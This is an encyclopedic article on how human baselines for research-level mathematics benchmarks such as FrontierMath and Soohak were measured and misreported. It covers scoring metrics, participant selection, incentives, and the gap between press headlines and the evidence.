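# Human mathematician baselines on research-level mathematics benchmarks

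## What a human baseline is, and what has been mistaken for one

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers, used to compare systems. A human baseline is the score that people reach on the same problems under stated conditions of time, tools and team size. Any claim that a system is "superhuman" on a benchmark depends on such a score. A baseline is easy to get for school arithmetic, since a tester can give the problems to some pupils and mark their answers. It is harder to get for research-level mathematics because few people can attempt the problems, those few have other work, and each knows only a small part of the subject well. Researchers have measured very few research-level baselines, and people have often used other kinds of evidence instead.

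### FrontierMath

Much of the argument about people and machines at this level concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark from the nonprofit Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced it as a set of hundreds of original problems developed by Epoch with more than 60 mathematicians. The problems are unpublished so that their answers cannot be in a model's training data. They are also final-answer problems, meaning that the marker checks only the answer, which is a whole number or another exact object such as a matrix or symbolic expression, and never a proof. This makes automatic marking possible, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning or luck. Epoch therefore asked problem writers for "guessproof" answers, large or complicated enough that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

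Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may use up to a million tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes) on each problem. It can reason and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. The model earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

Epoch AI sorts the FrontierMath problems into four tiers. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, however, also describes Tier 3 as "research level". The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Since a June 2026 revision that corrected many errors, the counts are 295 and 43.

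OpenAI, whose models are tested on FrontierMath, funded the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement and got it only ahead of the December 2024 announcement of OpenAI's o3 model, which the company promoted using FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI's access matters for any comparison with people, who have not seen the problems before. The limited evidence from Tier 4 does not suggest that OpenAI's models benefited. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and that five of the eight problems its model GPT-5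 Pro solved in two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. This is reassuring, but the numbers are too small to settle the question.

### How to read a score

A model's benchmark score alone doesn't show how the model compares with specialists. A model that solves 25% of the problems is far behind if specialists solve 90% of them. If specialists solve only 20%, the model is slightly ahead and the problems are hard for everyone.

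FrontierMath started without a human baseline. In November 2024 the best models solved less than 2% of its problems, and Besiroglu and colleagues presented the result as a measure of the gap between AI and the "collective prowess" of mathematicians, though Epoch had no human score for comparison. Collective prowess is also an odd standard here, because every problem has an author who knows how to solve it. The authors together would therefore score close to 100% by construction, whatever any one of them would score alone. Bartosz Naskręcki, who wrote a problem for Tier 4, told Research in Poland (2025) that he did not think any mathematician in the world could solve all 50 problems in that tier.

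So it matters a good deal whether a human score belongs to one person, one team or many teams, and the same goes for the number of attempts a model gets. Take an invented test of ten problems, with three human teams and a model that attempts the whole set three times:

| | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| Team B | 1, 2 | 20% |
| Team C | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |
| Model, attempt 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
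| Model, attempt 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 40% |
| Model, attempt 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |

The *team average* is the mean share of problems that the teams solve, here 30%. The *combined score* is the share that at least one team solves, here 60% (problems 1 to 6). For the model, *pass@1* is the share it solves in one attempt, here 40%, and *pass@k* is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Its pass@3 is 50% (problems 1 to 5).

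The model beats the average team by 40% to 30%. It loses to the three teams together by 60% to 40%, or by 60% to 50% if it also gets three attempts. These comparisons are all accurate, but a careless or biased reporter could also write "50% against 30%", which compares three attempts by the model with one by each team. The combined score and pass@k never fall when a tester adds another team or attempt, because one success is enough to count a problem as solved. They rise faster when the teams or attempts solve different problems. Team C solved three problems that no other team did, whereas the model's attempts mostly solved the same problems as one another.

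Real models behave in the same way. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. The two runs together solved eight problems, which Epoch AI reported as a pass@2 of 17%.

Even a pass@1 score depends on the test conditions. OpenAI's results for o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath differed from Epoch's, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing time, or the results may differ because OpenAI tested on an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch on a later set of 290. A human score would have to be compared with a model's result under one particular set-up.

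### Two early measurements

Researchers had compared people with models on easier mathematics some years before. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) states that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. OpenAI also tested a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 on problems from the collection. The children scored 60%, and OpenAI's system scored 55% on the same problems.

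The remark about the bright student is consistent with the children's result, since the children were younger and had not been selected for brightness. But a reader who took the remark for a human baseline would have put that baseline at 100%. The system wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, and a second model, which the researchers had trained to judge them, picked one to submit. Only that answer counted, so the result is not pass@100, which Cobbe and colleagues reported separately as test@100, but the system still had many more tries than one. In October 2026, Mint noted that OpenAI's top model had easily handled the same exam by 2023. The 60% figure is still valid for those children on that test, but it does not describe people in general.

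*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) reports the scores of six university students on 20 high-school competition problems drawn at random from its test set. The students had one hour and had to do all calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, one who was indifferent to it solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. A student who had reached the United States olympiad several times solved 18, as did a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models at the time averaged between 3.0% and 6.9%.

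The six human scores average 72%, but their range, from 40% to 90%, is more useful because it shows how much a "human" score depends on who takes the test. The conditions also mattered, since both of the gold medallist's errors were arithmetic slips that a calculator would probably have caught. Hendrycks and colleagues added that experts would in theory reach 100% given enough time. That may well be right, but they did not test it. The experiment was small, with six people and 20 problems, so one problem changes a person's score by five percentage points. However, readers can see who the people were, how long they had and what they could use.

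### Estimates and impressions

For research-level problems, the usual substitute for such a test has been an estimate of how long the work would take. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that FrontierMath problems typically take specialists hours or days. For Tier 4, Epoch has estimated weeks, and Naskręcki has said that a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month just to find an approach. Problem authors give such figures in good faith, but they know the trick that makes their own problem soluble and have not watched anyone else look for it. An estimate in hours also can't be converted into a score, because it doesn't specify how many specialists would succeed in that time and how many would give up or submit a wrong answer.

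First reactions to the problems have the same weakness. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said that the problems Epoch showed him were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. His reaction is evidence of how specialised the problems are, but not of what he would have scored with a day and a library, or of what a specialist in the right area would have scored in an hour.

Mathematicians have also given their views of the models, most systematically in *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025). Fourteen mathematicians read 29 reasoning traces, the written record of a model's working, from OpenAI's o3-mini-high on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the traces ended in a correct answer. In about two thirds of the 29, the readers gave the model at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results from the literature. About three quarters of all the traces contained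 invented or misremembered material, and some of the correct answers rested on a conjecture that the model had not tried to prove. A score shows none of this, so such a study is better than a baseline for learning how a model gets its answers. But the mathematicians did not attempt the problems themselves, so their ratings cannot place the model above or below them. Mathematicians' frequent comparisons of models with "a good graduate student" have the same limitation, because no graduate student took the test.

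### The Berkeley symposium of May 2025

Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, held in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025, was the event the public most often mistook for a contest between mathematicians and a machine. Epoch AI held it to finish Tier 4 of FrontierMath. It had asked participants to bring a problem from their own research and work with colleagues on versions that current AI systems would fail to solve. About 30 people attended and worked in groups by field, with OpenAI's o4-mini available for testing their problems.

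The press described the meeting differently. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* described a "showdown" in which the model astonished some of the world's most renowned mathematicians. Live Science went further with *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, and BroBible followed with *Artificial Intelligence Beat 30 Of The World’s Best Mathematicians*. The mathematicians had struggled to write problems that the model could not solve, but the later headlines presented this as a defeat at solving problems.

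*Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, by a participant (Asok, 2025), gives a much drier account. Epoch had advertised the meeting on social media, and the non-disclosure agreement covered only the problems. Participants received a $1,500 stipend. Each problem needed a definite answer that a computer could check, that nobody could guess, and that the problem author's scripts could produce in under an hour. Participants spent most of the first day trying draft problems on the models, which solved some, and then repaired or replaced the drafts. According to *Scientific American*, an author earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini failed to solve, and the group had ten such problems by the end of the weekend.

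In this arrangement, people set the problems and the model tried to solve them, so its successes don't show that it outscored those people. A human baseline would have required number theorists who had not written the number theory problems to attempt them, with stated tools and under timed conditions, and someone to mark their answers alongside the model's. Nobody in Berkeley did this. The report that o4-mini took minutes to do work that would take an expert weeks or months therefore compares the model's observed time with an assumed time for the expert.

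The Tier 4 results do not show that mathematicians outperform the models, either. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that o4-mini solved 6.3% of the finished Tier 4, the best result of any model at the time. But the benchmark's authors had been discarding problems that models could solve or making them harder, so the low score is partly a product of that selection. There is also no human score to compare it with.

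The weekend did produce some looser evidence. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped judge the problems and worked for Epoch as a freelance consultant, watched o4-mini solve in about ten minutes a question he considered good material for a doctorate. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview from the symposium, Ono says that a quick survey asked participants to predict which problems had proved hard, and that they were "not very good at that". According to Asok, the models handled standard methods in combinatorics and searched the literature well, but showed no aptitude for geometric reasoning, and some of their correct answers came from solving a much simpler problem that happened to have the same answer. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono is more measured than the headlines, later recalling that o4-mini "might not get the right answer" but knew the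 right papers. This evidence supports the view that the model was stronger than many specialists had expected, but it doesn't show how the model would have compared with those specialists on the same problems.

Models have since gone well beyond what anyone saw in Berkeley, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) credits AI systems with significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics as of July 2026. A percentage score on a benchmark needs a human baseline, but a solution to an open problem does not, because no person had solved the problem before. Epoch had collected a baseline for FrontierMath two months before the symposium, when eight teams solved an average of 19% of 23 problems under a time limit. o4-mini scored 22% on the same problems.

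## The 2025 FrontierMath competition, from sign-up to score

### Purpose and money

Epoch wanted a human baseline partly because FrontierMath's problems were secret, so outsiders could not read them and judge what a score of 10% or 20% meant. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, admitted this on the forum LessWrong. He said Epoch's plans for easing the problem included a competition at the end of that month "to establish a sort of human baseline".

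Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose causes include the risks of advanced AI, funded the competition. Epoch received $70,000 in March 2025, according to *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025), a grant record from Good Ventures, a foundation that Open Philanthropy advises. The grant was partly for a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt a subset of the problems, and partly for checking that the benchmark captured everything the models could do. It helped that someone other than OpenAI paid for the human baseline, since OpenAI had funded the benchmark and the headline comparison would involve one of its models.

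### Sign-up and selection

In its sign-up notice, *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch AI invited mathematicians to an event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. The event was scheduled to run from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m., with the competition from 12:30 to 5 p.m. Epoch offered every participant $150, a chance at a share of a $10,000 prize pool, and an acknowledgement in the eventual publication. Signing up did not guarantee a place, since Epoch expected to choose among the applicants.

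Entrants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for instance through a doctorate or, for undergraduates, a very strong record in competitions. About forty people took part at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a mix of undergraduates and subject-matter experts. Epoch AI counted participants as experts in a field if they named it as their preferred subject and either had a graduate degree in it or were studying for a doctorate in it. A first-year doctoral student could therefore be a team's expert in topology. The notice had promised the company of "leading mathematicians", but the entry rule did not guarantee it.

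Epoch divided the participants into eight teams of four or five. It tried to give each team at least one expert, and most teams had about as many undergraduates as experts.

Epoch later reported prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the first three places, with the $150 honorarium for the other participants. Those prizes total $2,200, far less than the advertised pool. Most likely, every member of a winning team received the full amount, which would bring the total for three teams of four or five people to between $8,800 and $11,000, but Epoch's wording is ambiguous. This somewhat affects participants' incentive to try hard, because each member of the first-place team would have received $1,000 if the prize was per person, but $200 to $250 if the team split it.

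### Rules for the people and for the model

Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Participants could use their laptops to search the internet and write code in any language. They could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

Apart from the time limit, these rules are close to the conditions of ordinary mathematical work, where mathematicians look up theorems they have forgotten and write programs to test patterns they suspect. The ban on generative AI was necessary for the result to be a human score. The ban on outside contact fixed the size of the team by preventing participants from consulting other experts.

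Epoch compared the teams with o4-mini-medium (OpenAI's o4-mini at medium reasoning effort), which it described as the best system on FrontierMath at the time. The teams and the model did not compete live. The o4-mini version linked in Epoch's description of its methods is dated 16 April 2025, more than two weeks after the competition, so Epoch probably ran the model on the same problems afterwards.

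The model worked under different rules from the teams. In Epoch's standard set-up, each run of a model's code must finish within 30 seconds, and the model cannot search the internet. It also gets a fresh allowance of tokens for every problem, whereas a team had to divide one afternoon among all 23. Epoch raised that allowance tenfold in November 2025 because models were running out more and more often. The limit is now a million tokens, so o4-mini presumably had about 100,000 per problem. The teams therefore had better access to the literature and could use a computer more freely, but the model did not have to decide which problems to skip.

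### The 23 problems

Seven of the problems were "general", meaning a clever undergraduate could be expected to understand them and make a start. The other sixteen were "advanced" and came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The general problems belonged to FrontierMath's Tiers 1 and 2, and the advanced ones to Tier 3, which was the highest tier at the time (Tier 4 was added later).

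Epoch chose problems that needed little background or that matched the background of the participating experts, because it wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge. FrontierMath as a whole covers so many fields that a person would fail most of it because they didn't know the definitions. Epoch acknowledged that its selection favoured the people. Whether that was fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know whether a model can replace a number theorist should compare them on number theory problems. But a model that can attempt problems in every field has a real advantage over a person who can't, and the selection removed much of that advantage.

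Epoch dropped an eighth general problem because its author turned out to be one of the competitors. Keeping it would have given that person's team an unearned point and, if no other team solved it, raised the combined score from 8 out of 23 (35%) to 9 out of 24 (38%).

The overlap between problem authors and competitors is unsurprising, because Epoch recruited both from a small group of people who are good at this sort of problem. According to *Linus Tang Resume*, Tang, a student at MIT, took part in the competition and had earlier written ten problems that Epoch accepted for FrontierMath. Epoch rated six of them at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad or the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Tang doesn't say whether the dropped problem was one of his. Removing a competitor's own problem deals with the obvious unfairness, but a problem author also knows what Epoch's problems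 tend to look like and how their answers are hidden, and that author's team keeps this advantage on the remaining 23 problems.

### The points rule

Teams earned one point for each correct answer to a general problem and two for each correct answer to an advanced problem. Epoch also divided the problems into five domains, one for the general problems and one for each of the four advanced fields, and gave teams an extra point for every domain in which they had at least one correct answer. The maximum score was 44, with 7 points for the general problems, 32 for the advanced problems and 5 for the domains.

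Epoch adopted this rule because it wanted answers from across the subject and feared that the teams would otherwise spend the afternoon on the general problems. This was a sensible concern, since a human baseline for research-level mathematics is of little use if the teams skip the research-level problems.

However, the score that Epoch published, and compared with the model's, is the plain share of problems solved. The two measures can rank teams quite differently:

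| A team's correct answers | Share of the 23 problems | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Three general | 13% | 4 |
| Two general, one advanced | 13% | 6 |
| Three advanced, in one field | 13% | 7 |
| Three advanced, in three fields | 13% | 9 |
| Six general | 26% | 7 |

A team with three correct answers could thus have beaten a team with six. The prize winners can't be identified from the percentages and may not be the teams that solved the most problems.

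The rule also affects how a sensible team uses its time. Suppose a team has solved one general problem, and one member has an hour left. She thinks she has a 60% chance of solving another general problem in that hour, and a 25% chance of solving an advanced problem in a domain where the team has solved nothing. The general problem would earn one point and the advanced problem three (two for the answer and one for the new domain). Her expected gain is 0.6 points from the general problem and 0.75 from the advanced one, so she should try the advanced one. But the published score counts each problem equally, and her choice lowers her expected contribution to it from 0.6 problems to 0.25.

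If the teams played for the prizes, their published scores are probably somewhat lower than they could have been. The model had no such incentive, since its instructions offered one point for each correct answer and it took the problems one at a time. Teamwork would have reduced the effect, because the undergraduates could work through the general problems while the experts tried the advanced ones. But an expert in algebraic geometry who spent three hours failing to solve a problem in that field could have helped with the general set instead. Epoch could have avoided this difficulty by also reporting the model's score in points, or by paying for each problem solved, though teams might then have made no serious attempts at the advanced ones.

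### The results

Epoch AI reported that the teams generally solved between 13% and 26% of the problems and that the average was 19%. These percentages are easier to judge as numbers of problems:

| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the teams' usual range | 3 | 13% |
| Team average | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 22% |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 6 | 26% |
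| Combined score of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

The model beat the average team by about six tenths of a problem. If it had missed one more problem, it would have scored 17%, below the average team. Even if the 23 problems were a random sample of some larger set, the model's 22% score would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, three times its lead over the average team. Epoch called the two results roughly on par. At least one team did better than the model, solving six problems (26%) to the model's five.

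Within two weeks, the result had been cited without its qualifications. In June 2025 Ho and colleagues opened their study of reasoning traces by recalling that o4-mini had "outperformed the average team of mathematicians". This is true of the scores, but it leaves out that the margin was less than one problem and that about half of a typical team were undergraduates.

By the combined score, the people solved eight problems and the model solved five, but Epoch thought this score too generous to the people because the model had only one attempt. Epoch also thought the team average too harsh, because no team had an expert in every advanced field. It judged that human performance on these problems lay between the two, at about 20% to 30%. That range is a judgement about what a better-balanced team would have scored, since no such team took part.

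The teams and the models largely found the same problems easy. Between them, the teams solved eight of the 23 problems, and o4-mini solved five of those eight. If the model's five had been a random selection from the 23, the chance of all five being among the teams' eight would have been about 1 in 600. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, solved the same five in Epoch's preliminary tests. Neither model solved the other three, and no team or model solved the remaining fifteen.

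OpenAI had access to the problems and Google did not, yet Google's Gemini did just as well as o4-mini. An unfair advantage therefore isn't needed to explain o4-mini's score, though OpenAI's access may still have helped.

In a footnote, Epoch also breaks the results down by how much background each problem required. Eight of the 23 problems required no more than an undergraduate background. (These are not quite the same as the seven general problems.) On the eight, o4-mini and the average team each scored around 50%, and the teams together solved six, or 75%. It follows that the eight teams together solved two of the other fifteen problems, and o4-mini solved one.

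An average team solved 4.4 problems, and about four of them must have come from the undergraduate-background group. The points rule was meant to draw people towards the advanced problems. Perhaps it did, and they spent hours on those problems with little success, or perhaps they saw that the problems were too hard and went back to the general ones. The scores are compatible with both explanations. Either way, the 19% mostly measures how well undergraduates and young experts do on hard problems with modest prerequisites. It provides very little information about how specialists do on research-level problems in their own fields, except that the specialists on these teams hardly ever finished one in an afternoon.

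Errors in the problems may have lowered everyone's score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, from which the competition's problems came. If the competition's problems had errors at the same rate, about ten of the 23 were affected. Some errors will have been harmless, but where the answer key was wrong, a team or model with a correct solution would have received no credit. The fifteen problems that nobody solved are the obvious place to look for such cases. If five of them were impossible to get right as marked, excluding those five would raise the average team's score to 24%, o4-mini's to 28% and the eight teams' combined score to 44%. The order would stay the same, so the comparison between people and the model is more reliable than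 the human score alone.

### The organisers' caveats and forecast

Epoch acknowledged several weaknesses in its result. The 23 problems were a small and unrepresentative part of FrontierMath. Most participants came from the Boston area, where few mathematicians specialize in analysis. There were also fewer experts than Epoch wanted; it would have preferred teams made up entirely of experts, with each team covering all four advanced fields. Epoch thought that people might have done much better with more time, and it warned that FrontierMath's questions do not directly represent mathematical research. Most of these caveats suggest that the human score was too low. The main reason to think it was too high is that the problems were chosen to suit the participants.

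Epoch also raised the possibility that the model was guessing. Ho and colleagues studied this in o3-mini-high, an earlier OpenAI model. They defined "cheesing" as reaching a correct answer without the reasoning that the problem's author intended. The mathematicians who read the model's traces found some cheesing in a substantial minority of its correct answers. If o4-mini was similar, most of its five solutions involved no cheesing. A human team could have cheesed too, since only its answers counted.

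Epoch concluded that AI was not yet unambiguously superhuman on FrontierMath. In a footnote, it added that AI systems were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark, if one does not care about isolating reasoning from knowledge. The two claims are consistent because the footnote uses a different reference group, a single team facing 300 problems from every part of mathematics. Such a team, unlike o4-mini, would be unfamiliar with most of the subjects. But Epoch had not tested any team on the full benchmark, so the footnote is an informed guess, and the competition's 19% and 35% are not evidence for it.

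Epoch roughly estimated that the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark was somewhere between 30% and 50%. It based this range on reweighting the competition's results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty, which raised the 19% and 35% to about 30% and 52%. If the estimate was right, Epoch wrote, AI would probably exceed the human level unambiguously by the end of 2025.

At the time, o4-mini scored 19% on the full benchmark, which coincidentally equals the team average on the 23 problems. A model would have to solve about 1.6 times as many problems to reach the bottom of Epoch's range, and more than 2.6 times as many to pass the top. The top is the natural test of whether a model is "unambiguously" ahead of people, since a score of 40% would beat only the lower human estimate.

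## Choosing the participants

About half the members of a typical team in the FrontierMath competition were undergraduates. If Epoch had given the same problems under the same rules to professors of number theory, it would have got a different score, which people would also have called a human baseline. Anyone who runs such a test therefore has to decide first which people the baseline should represent.

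### Four kinds of participant

In practice the choice lies between strong undergraduates, medallists from mathematical contests, people with doctorates, and specialists whose field matches each problem.

Strong undergraduates are easy to find and have the standard courses fresh in their minds. Their score shows how far general ability goes without specialised training, so it is a fair baseline for problems that need only an undergraduate background. On a problem about moduli spaces, their score mostly reflects that they haven't studied the subject. Contest medallists have also practised for years at finding short solutions to self-contained problems under time limits. The olympiad gold medallist who did so well in Hendrycks and colleagues' test was solving competition problems, which medallists train for.

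A doctorate shows that someone has completed research in one narrow field. Outside that field, a PhD holder may know little more than a good student, and may have forgotten much of what the student recently learned. The score of a group of PhD holders from different fields is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on how many of the problems fall in a participant's field.

Most people who hear that a model is "better than mathematicians" assume the comparison is with matched specialists. These are by far the most expensive choice. Three specialists for each of 79 problems could require 237 people, or fewer if several problems came from the same field.

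A bad match between participants and problems tends to show in the results. A more qualified group may score below a less qualified one, or participants may not attempt most of the problems. Their correct answers may also come mainly from problems that need little background, as happened in Epoch's competition. None of these signs proves a mismatch by itself, since very hard problems and a short time limit have similar effects.

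### When the specialist is the problem's author

The person who wrote a problem is the closest possible match for it, but makes a useless baseline. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which four AI systems attempted ten such problems. Expert referees graded the proofs, and the best system solved six. In a Nature news report, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) concluded that the systems had fallen short of the "problem-solving skills of top mathematicians".

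The human score in that comparison is guaranteed to be ten out of ten, because contributors submitted only problems they had solved. FrontierMath's problem writers would be guaranteed a perfect score for the same reason. Before submitting, the contributors also tried their problems on several AI models, which solved none of the ten. Abouzaid and colleagues set out to measure AI systems rather than people, so the headline is at fault for the comparison.

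An AI system can match a human score of this kind but cannot beat it. First Proof (2026) reported that in the next round, in October 2026, the best system solved nine of the ten problems, and at least one system solved each of the ten. By the headline's reasoning, humans would still have outperformed AI by one problem.

Journalists can also be imprecise when they compare AI with humans. In First Proof's first round, various AI systems solved over half the problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described this as "arguably the moment they finished graduate school", although nobody had measured how many of those problems a graduate student could solve.

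First Proof shows that an organiser can recruit matched specialists. Abouzaid and colleagues asked the problem authors to suggest people qualified to grade the solutions. After several rounds of invitations, they had thirty referees, three for each problem, for a two-day meeting at Harvard. If the referees had spent the two days trying to solve the problems before seeing any solutions, the project would have had a specialist baseline. An author may suggest colleagues who have already heard about the result, so the organiser would have to ask about that first.

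### The Soohak study

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, compared several kinds of participant on one set of problems. Soohak is a final-answer benchmark, newly written by mathematicians for a South Korean government project to develop national AI models. Its human test had 25 participants in five teams of five, and each team had its own profile:

| Team | Profile | Main credentials | Attempted | Solved, out of 79 |
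|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer science students with olympiad experience | 7 honourable mentions and 2 bronze medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | not stated | fewer than 25 |
| B | Mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience | 1 IMO silver medal, several other contest medals | 38 | 30 (38%) |
| C | Mathematics students with top olympiad results | 2 IMO gold medals, 1 IMO silver medal, programming medals | 44 | 25 (32%) |
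| D | Mathematics students with a programming bent | National medals in mathematics and informatics | not stated | at most 25 |
| E | Researchers | 5 PhD holders in mathematics and computer science | not stated | fewer than 25 |

The 79 problems, a sample from the benchmark, consisted of 49 easier "calibration" problems and 30 from the Challenge set, which Son and colleagues aimed at graduate-level mathematics and the edges of research. The teams had a nominal 4.5 hours, the same as Epoch's, and each participant received $340. They could write programs, use computer algebra systems and search the internet, but could not use AI. Each model attempted the same 79 problems once.

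Son and colleagues disclose that conditions varied between sessions and warn that this may have added noise to the scores, but they don't say what the differences were or which teams they affected. They compare people who worked in a shared room with people who worked in isolation, so at least some people worked in each setting.

The five teams together solved 40 problems (50.6%). Google's Gemini-3-Pro solved 48 (60.8%) and was the only model to beat the teams' combined score, although several models beat team B, the best single team. Team B was right on 79% of the problems it attempted, and team C on 57%.

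Surprisingly, the researchers (team E) ranked below both team B and team C. Son and colleagues give no score for them in the text, but the ranking means that they solved at most 24 problems (30%). The human baseline would have been 30% or less if an organiser had recruited only team E, and 38% with only team B. A model that scored 35% would be "superhuman" by the first baseline but not by the second.

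### Why the researchers came behind

Son and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the task's format and the researchers' expertise, "not an ability gap". They think the short time budget rewarded the quick solutions that contestants practise, and the range of subjects made deep knowledge of any one less useful. The second point is plausible, because Soohak's full collection is classified into 38 subject areas and five people can know only a few of those well.

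A simpler explanation may be that the test contained few problems at the researchers' level. Son and colleagues used an AI model to sort their whole collection by type. It labelled about 12% of the easier part and 57% of the Challenge set as graduate level or beyond. The calibration problems presumably came from the easier part. If the 79 problems followed those proportions, only about 23 called for graduate training, while about 35 were olympiad-style. Former olympiad contestants would have an advantage on such a test even with a week to do it.

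This is still a mismatch, but the remedy is different. The organiser should allow more time if the time budget was the main cause, or change the mix of problems if that was. Separate scores for the calibration and Challenge problems would help to tell these apart, because if there were too few suitable problems, the researchers should have caught up on the Challenge set. Even then, 30 problems would provide limited evidence. Son and colleagues say that a small number of hard problems often fails to separate people at PhD level, which is why they included more hard problems than a random sample would have had.

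Team size can't explain the ranking, because all five teams were the same size. Having only one team of each kind matters more, because the researchers' score came from five people on one day, and another five might have done better or worse. Epoch assembled its eight teams in roughly the same way, and their scores still varied by about a factor of two.

Son and colleagues conclude that contest training drives performance on their test. But team C solved five fewer problems than team B despite a much better olympiad record, with two gold medals and a silver to team B's single silver. This may be because the teams divided up the work differently. If so, how a team works can change its score by about five problems, and this may also explain part of the researchers' lower score. The researchers could have trailed team C by a single problem, which would leave little to explain.

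Low engagement is harder to rule out. Son and colleagues had the impression that people in a shared room were more engaged than people working in isolation, but they don't say where the researchers worked. They also noticed that participants avoided long, notation-heavy problems, even ones that were not especially difficult, while the models put similar effort into every problem. The number of problems the researchers attempted would help show whether they were engaged. If they attempted 45 and got most wrong, they were trying but lacked either the knowledge or the time. If they attempted 20 and got most right, they may have been choosy or bored.

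Mismatch between the researchers and the test is the most likely explanation, because they had only a few hours for problems spanning dozens of subjects, probably with more olympiad problems than graduate ones. But the evidence is not enough to establish that the cause was "not an ability gap". Supporting that claim would require giving the researchers problems from their own fields, or more time, and seeing their scores rise. Son and colleagues could start by checking in their existing data whether each researcher's correct answers came from his or her own field.

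Team E's result is also unsuitable as a baseline for research mathematicians. Its members held PhDs in mathematics and computer science, and most, but not necessarily all, had published mathematical research. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a team of PhD holders can score below a team of good undergraduates on a broad, timed, final-answer test, so a doctorate alone is a poor criterion for choosing participants.

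### Pay and motivation

Soohak participants each received $340, or about $76 an hour, and Son and colleagues mention no prizes. Epoch paid a $150 honorarium, or $33 an hour, but the best teams could win more. A flat fee gives people a reason to take part, but not to persist in the fourth hour, when they have done the easy problems and the rest look hopeless. Prizes give them a reason to keep working, provided that they reward the same thing as the published score.

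The same fee is also worth more to some participants than to others. For a student, $340 is good pay for an afternoon. A professor could have earned more from the same project by writing problems, since Son and colleagues paid contributors between $36 and $3,623 per accepted problem. The contributors they interviewed said a Challenge problem often took a day or more to write, but the top rate was more than ten times what a participant in the human test received.

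People also select themselves by accepting or declining the invitation. Someone who spends a free day on 79 timed problems for a modest fee probably enjoys solving problems under time pressure, and former contestants are more likely to enjoy this than specialists in partial differential equations. A low fee can therefore tilt a sample towards contest skills even when the organiser has invited everyone on equal terms.

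The fees for Soohak's 25 participants came to $8,500, in a project with a budget of about $550,000, of which $260,000 was set aside for the problem writers. For $34,000, Son and colleagues could have paid a hundred people the same fee and had four teams of each kind instead of one. Time limited them more than money did, because they had four months for everything from recruiting contributors to running the human test. Researchers may care more about credit than cash. Soohak's problem writers could choose money, authorship of the paper or both, and an organiser could offer the test's participants the same choice.

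### Keeping AI out

Both studies banned AI. Son and colleagues prohibited language models and also asked participants to avoid the AI features of search engines, to prevent accidental help. Allowing internet search while banning AI made sense a few years ago, but the two are now difficult to separate because a search for a theorem can bring up an AI-written answer above the links.

Mathematicians are also using AI more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted on arXiv in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

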